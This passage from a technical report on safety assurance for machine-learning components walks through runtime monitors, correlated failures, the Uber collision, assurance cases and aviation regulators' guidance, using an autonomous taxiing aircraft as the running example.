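Together the three monitors removed nearly half the hazard, but they rejected 41 per cent of all the pictures, and rejecting that many at random would have removed almost as much. The network was wrong on 17.7 per cent of the pictures they accepted, compared with 20.2 per cent before monitoring. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, but only the internal monitor clearly did better than chance. The advantage of the other two is small enough to be luck.

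This comparison understates the operational-domain monitor's usefulness a little, because about a fifth of the test pictures came from outside the standard approach, where the network should not operate even if it is right. The input monitor also has a different purpose, as tests on corrupted pictures showed. Under heavy blur, the network failed on 61.6 per cent of the pictures, but the input monitor rejected them all, so no hazard remained. Under a medium frosted-glass blur, however, the input monitor missed about 85 per cent of the errors. In the heaviest noise, the internal monitor missed 94 per cent, probably because the noise also disturbed the internal values it relies on.

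Dario and colleagues judged the availability too low for safety-critical use. They also treated each picture separately, so their figures don't show how often a landing would go wrong or how much filtering would help.

### Monitors that estimate the risk ahead

The landing monitors assess the current picture. A monitor can also use everything observed so far to estimate the probability of an accident over the next few seconds. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (Skurka, Junges and colleagues, 2026) does this with a hidden Markov model. The model has states that the monitor can't observe directly, such as the true positions of an aircraft and a truck. It gives a probability for every move between states and for every sensor reading in each state. The monitor calculates from a sequence of readings which states are likely and how often they lead to a collision.

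The researchers learned the probabilities from simulation and stored each one as a range. The ranges start wide and shrink as data accumulate. The monitor reports the highest risk consistent with all of them. If the probability that a truck near the runway will enter it is between 0.1 and 0.3, the monitor uses 0.3, so it rates a situation the simulations seldom reached as dangerous until there is evidence that it isn't. The learning procedure also identifies sequences in which the highest and lowest possible risks are far apart, and runs more simulations around them.

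In one benchmark, an aircraft descends towards a runway that ground vehicles cross. The model has 1,170 states, and the monitor uses 15 readings to estimate the risk over the next 25 steps. Skurka and colleagues compared their monitors with an ideal one that used the true probabilities but the same noisy readings. Their monitors missed fewer dangerous sequences than the ideal one and raised only slightly more false alarms. On a benchmark with two robots, a model with single probabilities instead of ranges underestimated the risk in almost half the sequences, though usually only slightly. Monitors trained directly on the data, without a model of the system, were less accurate.

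Using ranges of probabilities takes more computing time. On another robot benchmark, each estimate took 20 milliseconds, compared with 1.8 for single probabilities and 0.003 for a simple regression. That is fast enough for 10 frames a second. However, on a model with 10,760 states, all the monitors were far from the ideal, and on one with 21,520 states, the experiment did not finish within 12 hours. The monitor is certain to be cautious only if the model has the right states and the true probabilities lie inside the ranges. With some variables withheld in a toy benchmark based on snakes and ladders, it sometimes underestimated the risk. A simulator that leaves out fog would be a more serious case of the same problem.

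### When the monitor fails together with the network

Multiplying the miss rates of two perception systems gives the rate at which both miss the same obstacle only if their failures are independent. Some situations are hard for both systems, so if each misses one obstacle in 10,000, together they may miss more than the one in 100 million that multiplying gives.

Suppose one encounter in 1,000 involves low sun on a wet surface, and in those encounters each system misses one obstacle in ten. If neither ever fails otherwise, each still misses one in 10,000 overall. The probability that both miss is 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one in 100,000, a thousand times worse than the product. In general,

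P(both fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails) + covariance,

where the covariance measures how far the two systems' failure probabilities rise and fall together from one situation to another. Here the two systems fail independently within each encounter, and the shared difficulty alone causes the excess.

Bloomfield and Rushby say that there is no feasible way to validate independence at the level strong claims need. To confirm directly a rate of one joint miss in 100 million, testers would need 300 million independent encounters without one, the kind of testing the multiplication was supposed to avoid. Hard cases also don't seem to become rarer as developers work through them. Tests can support modest confidence in independence or reveal its absence.

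A monitor may also fail in the same conditions as the network it checks. A monitor that detects 99 per cent of the network's errors in pictures taken at noon may detect a much smaller share in glare, where the network makes most of its errors. This is more likely if the two share a camera, training data or internal features. The Simplex guarantee has the same problem, because it assumes that the sensors the switch relies on are accurate.

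Diversity is still worth having. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than single ones, though nobody can predict by how much in a particular case. In the layered design they recommend, the safety claim depends on the emergency brake, so a mistaken belief in independence reduces availability somewhat but doesn't invalidate the safety argument.

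The second system can have its own sensors, or use the same ones with different software. It can also have an easier task, such as keeping a wide margin around every object, whatever its type. But the two systems will sometimes disagree, and the rule for resolving disagreements can introduce new failures.

### The Uber collision of 2018

The Uber test car that killed a woman walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona had cameras, radar and lidar. Its software combined their results using a priority scheme that favoured first one sensor and then another. Bloomfield and Rushby reproduce the software's sequence of classifications.

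| Seconds before impact | Classification | Sensor |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Radar |
| 5.2 | Other | Lidar |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Lidar |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Lidar |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Lidar |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Lidar |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Lidar |

Diverse sensors didn't help, because the software never settled on one classification. A monitor that checked each result separately might have found nothing wrong, since vehicles and bicycles are both ordinary things to find on a road. The sign of trouble was that the label kept changing, and Dario and colleagues list checks for labels that flip or objects that vanish between frames. A rule that raised an alarm at the third change of label would have done so at least 2.7 seconds before impact. With 2.7 seconds' warning, a car that starts braking after half a second, at 7 metres per second squared, can stop in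 time from any speed up to about 110 kilometres per hour. With 1.2 seconds' warning, the limit is about 35 kilometres per hour.

That rule is easy to write once the timeline of the collision is known. Labels may also flicker for bushes, signs and parked bicycles, and one collision isn't enough to estimate the rule's false-alarm rate. Engineers would have to measure that rate by running the rule over many hours of ordinary driving.

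## Combining the evidence and judging whether it is enough

Monitors, proofs and test runs each depend on assumptions that need other evidence. In an assurance case, engineers list those assumptions and show the evidence for each one.

### An assurance case for the taxiing aircraft

Suppose the top claim is that the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the centreline in at most one run in 1,000 when it taxis at 5 metres per second on dry pavement, on the surveyed taxiways of one airport. That is weak assurance, but it might be enough if the worst outcome is rolling slowly onto grass. Hitting a baggage truck is a separate hazard and needs its own claim.

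| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumption left over | What covers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 8 metres the wheels are still on the pavement | Taxiway survey, aircraft dimensions | The survey is up to date | A new survey after building work |
| The aircraft stays within about 5 metres if offset errors stay below 2 metres and heading errors below 5 degrees | Proof about the controller and a model of the aircraft's motion | The errors stay below those limits, and the model is right | The monitor; track tests of turning |
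| The monitor raises an alarm when an error passes its limit | Tests against surveyed positions, proof of the monitor's code | The satellite position is accurate to 0.5 metres | Receiver tests beside buildings |
| After an alarm, the aircraft stops before it reaches 8 metres | Braking tests | The pavement is dry and the brakes work | A rain sensor; a brake check before each run |
| The tests match conditions in service | Airport records | Future traffic resembles past traffic | Operating data |
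| The aircraft runs the software that engineers tested | File checks, repeat tests on the aircraft's computer | Nobody changes a file later | Control of every update |

### How a proof's assumption becomes a monitor's check

The controller's contract guarantees that the aircraft stays within 1.01 × (*b* + 0.6*h*) metres of the centreline if the network's errors never exceed *b* metres and *h* degrees. With *b* = 2 and *h* = 5, the limit is 5.05 metres. The monitor has to check during operation that the errors stay within 2 metres and 5 degrees.

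To do this, it compares the network's offset with a satellite position. If the satellite position can be wrong by 0.5 metres, a difference of 1.5 metres could mean that the network is wrong by 2 metres, so the alarm has to come at 1.5. Similarly, if an inertial heading is accurate to 1 degree, the heading alarm has to come at 4 degrees.

If the aircraft brakes in a straight line after an alarm at this speed, it drifts at most another 2.9 metres, even at the largest heading error allowed. It stops about 7.9 metres out, just inside the limit.

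The 0.5-metre figure has to come from tests. Engineers tow the aircraft along the taxiways and compare the satellite position with a survey. If reflections from a terminal building raise the largest error to 1.2 metres, the alarm threshold falls to 0.8 metres. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* likewise recommends using verification to find the condition to monitor and tests to find the numbers that no specification contains. It adds that a threshold set by testing is still not a formal guarantee.

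The case also exposes a problem with the network's heading estimates. The version that Păsăreanu and colleagues tested had an average heading error of 7.86 degrees, so a heading alarm at 4 degrees would probably stop the aircraft in nearly every run. The developers would have to either improve the estimates or have the monitor check the weaker assumption that Păsăreanu and colleagues computed, which excludes only the mistakes that can lead the aircraft off the taxiway.

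### Adding up the failure rates

Suppose an improved network breaks the contract in one run in 20, and the monitor misses one in 100 of those breaches. The missed breaches then cause a failure in at most one run in 2,000. If all other causes, such as brake failure, add one in 5,000, the total is 7 in 10,000, which meets the claim. The multiplication is valid only if engineers measure the miss rate on the network's own breaches.

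To show a miss rate of at most one in 100, engineers need 299 independent breaches, all detected. At one breach in 20 runs, that takes about 6,000 runs, as many as they would need to show that the complete system fails at most once in 2,000 runs. Dividing the claim doesn't reduce testing by itself. Dividing it does help if engineers can provoke breaches deliberately, for instance with a badly trained network, though provoked breaches may be easier to detect than natural ones. It also helps after retraining, because the evidence about the brakes, controller and pavement remains valid.

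Combining subclaims also lowers confidence. If engineers have 95 per cent confidence in each of three subclaims, their confidence that all three are true may be as low as 85 per cent. To have 95 per cent confidence in all three together, they need about 98.3 per cent in each, which raises the number of failure-free tests required for each subclaim from 3/*p* to about 4.1/*p*.

### Checking the case against operating data

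In an earlier example, the aircraft fails in one run in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at dusk, and engineers assumed 2 per cent of runs would be at dusk. The top claim becomes false if more than 9 per cent of runs are at dusk, so the assurance case should state that limit.

If 12 of the first 200 runs are at dusk, the assumed share of 2 per cent is almost certainly wrong, because with that share 12 or more dusk runs would occur less than once in 1,000 times. At the observed share of 6 per cent, the failure rate is about 7 in 10,000, which is still within the claim. But the 95 per cent upper limit on the share is about 9.6 per cent, so the operator should restrict taxiing at dusk until more data arrive.

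Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend safety performance indicators, measurements taken during operation to check whether a supporting claim still holds. Their example is a car that should keep at least one metre away from pedestrians. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or its safety case may be deficient.

For the taxiing aircraft, a good indicator is any offset above 5.05 metres without an alarm. The contract rules this out, so even one harmless occurrence would show that the monitor missed an error or that the aircraft doesn't move as the model predicts.

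### A running estimate of confidence

Some researchers have tried to express confidence in the whole system as a number. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* describes a model that calculates, while an aircraft taxies, the probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the centreline. The researchers call this probability an assurance measure.

The model is a dynamic Bayesian network, a set of linked probability tables used to update a belief about a hidden quantity as observations arrive. The hidden quantity is the aircraft's true offset, divided into nine ranges, seven of them within the 2-metre limit. The observations are the camera picture, the neural network's two estimates, and the output of a detector for unusual pictures.

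At each step, the model starts from its previous estimate of the offset, predicts the effect of the controller's steering, and revises the result using the new picture. A set of 280 decision trees, trained on pictures with known offsets, converts each picture into probabilities for the nine ranges. The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities of the seven inner ranges, and was about 95 per cent in one scenario. The model can also predict about two seconds ahead, a period chosen to match the time the aircraft would take to leave the runway after passing the 2-metre limit.

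The researchers compared the model with the neural network's own offset estimate in a flight simulator. They had trained the tables on about 37,000 pictures. In the first three rows below, the neural network had learned only from afternoon pictures, and in the last two only from pictures taken in clear weather.

| Test conditions | Violations recognised by the network | Violations recognised by the model | Safe positions recognised by the network | Safe positions recognised by the model |
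|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7.30 a.m. | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Clear, 10.15 a.m. | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Overcast, 7.30 a.m. | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Overcast, 12.15 p.m. | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
| Clear, 11.45 a.m. | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

Under midday cloud, the neural network's estimates almost never showed that the aircraft was too far out, while the model detected nearly every violation. However, the model also classified a fifth of the safe positions as unsafe, and in the clear test at 11.45 it missed a fifth of the violations.

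These results show how well the model separates safe positions from unsafe ones, but not whether the aircraft is within the limit in 95 per cent of the cases where the model gives a 95 per cent probability of this. The model's probability also applies to a single moment, so it is not a failure rate per run.

The stopping rule may also fail when observations are unlike the model's training data. The researchers treated the claim as false when the model gave at least a 30 per cent probability that the aircraft was outside the limit, a threshold based on engineering judgement. They designed the model to spread probability evenly over the possible offsets when observations are unfamiliar. If that means equal probability for each of the nine ranges, the probability of being outside the limit is only 2/9, or 22 per cent, so this rule alone would not stop the aircraft even though the model's output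 gives no information about its position.

### Estimates for each situation

An alternative is to estimate performance separately for each set of conditions. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, divide the operational domain into situations, such as fog at dawn or dusk. For *r* successes and *s* failures in a situation, they calculate

uncertainty = 2 ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2)

estimate = *r* ÷ (*r* + *s* + 2) + base rate × uncertainty.

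The base rate is the success rate assumed before any data are collected, usually one half. When the situation is uncertain, the system divides each result between the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If fog is 80 per cent likely, a failure counts as 0.8 of a failure in fog and 0.2 of a failure in clear weather.

They applied the method to an object detector, counting how many of the labelled people it found in a large set of road photographs.

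| Situation | People in the pictures | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures pooled | 24,650 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58.1% | 0.0053 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0% | 0.0833 |

The pooled figure obscures the poor result in fog, where the detector found 5 of the 22 people. Herd and colleagues class this case as needing more testing because the data are scarce. However, the upper end of an ordinary 95 per cent interval for 5 out of 22 is about 45 per cent, so there is already good evidence that the detector does worse in fog. The interval is calculated as if the 22 people were independent, but several may have been in the same picture.

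When the researchers weighted the situations by how often each occurred, the overall estimate was again 65.3 per cent, but with 21 times the uncertainty of the pooled figure. This represents the uncertainty better, though it still depends on the assumptions. Changing the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 moves the estimate for fog from 21.7 to 28.3 per cent. The test data contained one truck on a foggy night, which the detector missed. The formula still estimates 33 per cent for that situation, entirely because of the assumed base rate.

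The method also depends on identifying the conditions correctly. When the researchers deliberately labelled some clear-day results as fog, the estimate for fog rose. A car that detects only 25 per cent of people in a single picture may still avoid more than 25 per cent of collisions, because it may detect someone in a later picture. Herd and colleagues leave combining several components to future work.

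*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* argues that engineers should not merge proofs, test statistics, simulations and field observations into one confidence score, because each has different limits. For example, two aircraft might both score 95 per cent rather than higher, one because nobody has tested it in fog and the other because its simulator draws shadows badly. The first needs tests in fog, but more runs in the same simulator would not help the second. Such scores are useful for choosing the next test or deciding when to slow down, but the people who approve a system need to see the evidence behind them.

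### Trust the guards or the learned component

Engineers disagree about which part of a system the argument for its dependability should be based on. In Bloomfield and Rushby's terms, engineers who rely on conventional guards take the dependability perspective, and those who rely on a carefully trained and tested learned component take the trustworthiness perspective.

The best argument for guards is that they can support a strong claim without anyone understanding the network. Suppose the learned system fails in one run in 1,000, and there is a 1 per cent chance that the guard contains any fault. A guard with no faults always works, so both can fail together only if the guard is faulty, and the probability of a joint failure is at most 1/1,000 × 1/100, or one in 100,000. This avoids the usual problem of dependent failures, because whether the guard contains a fault doesn't depend on how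 difficult a particular run is. But the 1 per cent figure must be justified separately, which is realistic only for a simple guard, and the probability of sensor and brake failures must be added to the total.

The best argument for the learned component is that a guard can't protect against something it can't detect. No conventional sensor system recognises everything that matters on a busy street, and a guard that only detects obstacles may brake late and hard. Better perception can identify danger earlier and allow a gentler response. It also reduces risks that no guard covers, such as blocking an ambulance. Bloomfield and Rushby accept these advantages but object that supporters of this position often don't realistically assess how much harm is possible and how much confidence is needed.

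They compare eight arrangements.

| Arrangement around the learned perception and planning | Can engineers assure the whole system? |
|---|---|
| No guard | No |
| A conventional backup guard with its own sensing | Yes, if the guard covers the hazards |
| A conventional check on planned actions, using the learned system's view of the surroundings | No, because it misses whatever the learned system misses |
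| Both the backup guard and the action check | Yes, with fewer emergency stops |
| A second learned perception system used only by the action check | No, unless something compares the two views |
| Two different perception systems that feed one shared view, with an action check | Weakly |
| The same, with a backup guard | Yes, with fewer emergency stops |
| The same, with several backup guards for different conditions | Yes, if engineers can also assure the component that selects the guard |

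All four arrangements with a "yes" include a conventional backup. Such a backup suits systems with a simple safe state that ordinary instruments can check, such as a geofenced drone or an aircraft that follows a surveyed line. It doesn't suit driving in mixed traffic or avoiding baggage trucks, where engineers have to rely partly on learned perception. They therefore need much more evidence about that perception and should make a weaker claim. For the taxiing aircraft, it is sensible to rely on guards for the centreline and to claim no more about obstacles than the learned component's tests support.

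### What aviation authorities ask for in 2026

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published detailed proposals but no final rules for learned components. EASA (2026) lists the evidence it expects, which includes:

- a stated function and operational domain
- controls on how developers select and label data
- verification, validation and robustness tests linked to the aircraft's safety assessment
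- control of software versions
- monitoring after the system enters service
- a realistic role for people, including training and the ability to override the system.

The amount of evidence needed depends on the risk and on how much the operation relies on the system. EASA suggests that a software tool used by an approved organisation may need no separate qualification if somebody checks its outputs fully and independently. This is similar to the argument for guards, although it applies to tools and not to aircraft controls.

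Under EASA's levels of automation, a taxiing system that acts under a pilot's supervision would probably be Level 2, and one that runs with little or no human intervention would be Level 3. In November 2025, the agency proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA says the specifications should maintain the current level of safety and could later extend to other areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. In June 2026, EASA opened a ten-week consultation on a further guidance paper that adds Level 3 systems and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error).

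European and US industry groups are writing a joint standard, ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish it in June 2026. By December 2026 it was still a draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* gave a publication target of 31 December. The supporting information and an analysis of reinforcement learning are due in June 2027. A developer can use the drafts to plan, but can't show compliance until the standard is published.

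The US FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* says AI must be shown to be safe before it is used in aviation. The roadmap, as quoted by the news site Unmanned Airspace, recommends collecting data in service to find deficiencies quickly. It also warns that developers can release updates only so often, because each one must be assured.

In *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components*, Agogino, Brat and colleagues at NASA (2024) suggest that the FAA ask developers to measure performance on independent test data at three stages: during development, after training, and after engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft. At each stage, developers would check that the gap between test error and training error stays within a limit. For example, if the average offset error is 1.0 metre on training pictures and 1.3 metres on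 test pictures, the gap is 0.3 metres. If the gap grows to 0.6 metres on the aircraft's computer, the conversion has probably damaged the network.

Agogino and colleagues also ask for evidence that the data are relevant, representative, complete and accurate. They acknowledge that measures of a network's performance are hard to translate into safety objectives, and they don't say how much evidence is enough. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a US report on research from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence. The kinds of evidence needed are therefore fairly clear in both Europe and the US, but the amount is still negotiated with the regulator.

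### Autonomous vehicles and defence systems

*Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* cites UL 4600, a 2020 standard for evaluating autonomous products, as part of a growing consensus on the value of assurance cases. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the standard has extensive requirements for safety performance indicators, so a developer has to keep testing the claims after the product is in use and cannot rely on clean pre-release tests alone.

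The US Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook on developmental testing finds no basis for interpolating between tests of a learned component. On this view, a test report for the taxiing aircraft would list the lighting, surfaces and positions tested, and good results at 9 a.m. and 2 p.m. would not count as evidence about noon.

### Proposals for systems built on foundation models

Engineers can't list the hazards of a large general-purpose model, because it might do almost anything. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend analysing a system with a specific job. In conventional hazard analysis, engineers consider what would happen if an output were late, wrong or absent. For a language model, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest adding conditions such as "is a lie" and "is biased".

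*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, from October 2026, sets out a research agenda for using foundation models in vehicles and robots. In the proposed design, the model converts sensor data into an explicit description of the scene, such as "person, 12 metres ahead, moving left", and includes the description's uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable. Conventional software then checks proposed actions against that description, and a Simplex fallback takes over if the checks fail.

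The same description would link the different kinds of evidence. Engineers would define test scenarios in terms of people, vehicles and distances, prove rules in those terms, and turn the rules into monitors. Field data could then invalidate one assumption without forcing them to discard the whole case. If a new model satisfied the same contract as the old one, they would need to regenerate only the affected evidence.

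For perception, that saving may be small. The paper acknowledges that the later checks can't make up for a pedestrian missing from the description. A replacement model therefore needs new tests to show that it describes real scenes as accurately as the old one, and those tests are usually the expensive part.

The proposals are more practical where software can check the model's work. TARGET, one system the paper describes, uses a language model to translate traffic rules into a restricted format. Conventional software then checks the result and builds driving tests from it. Another system, SAFE, turns accident reports into test scenarios. A mistake by either system can produce a poor test, but neither model controls a car. The paper recommends starting with tasks like these and treats verifying unrestricted general-purpose behaviour as a long-term challenge.

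### A reviewer's checklist

Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to challenge an assurance case by looking for anything that could overturn it. The following faults are common enough to check for in every review.

| Fault | Example from the taxiing aircraft | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| The property is not the hazard | A proof shows that small pixel changes barely alter the estimate, but the estimate is 4 metres wrong | The argument that links the property to the 8-metre limit |
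| Developers reused test data in training | Pictures that caused failures went into the training set, and the new network then passed on them | Fresh test data, and records of who had access |
| The model has changed | Engineers rounded the weights after completing the proof | Tests and proofs for the exact file on the aircraft |
| Nobody tested the fallback properly | Braking tests used a slow aircraft pointing straight ahead | Tests from the worst speed, heading and surface allowed |
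| The fallback creates another hazard | The aircraft stops on an active runway | A hazard analysis that includes other traffic |
| An average hides a bad condition | Good results by day outweigh failures at dusk | Results and numbers of runs for each important condition |
| The monitor fails with the network | Both need a visible centreline | The monitor's miss rate on the network's own errors |
| The units don't match | A 1 per cent error rate per picture supports a claim about whole runs | The calculation from pictures to runs |
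| The sample is smaller than it looks | 3,000 pictures come from one foggy morning | The number of independent runs and days |
| Nobody checks the operational profile | The case assumes 2 per cent of runs at dusk | Operating counts, and the share at which the claim becomes false |
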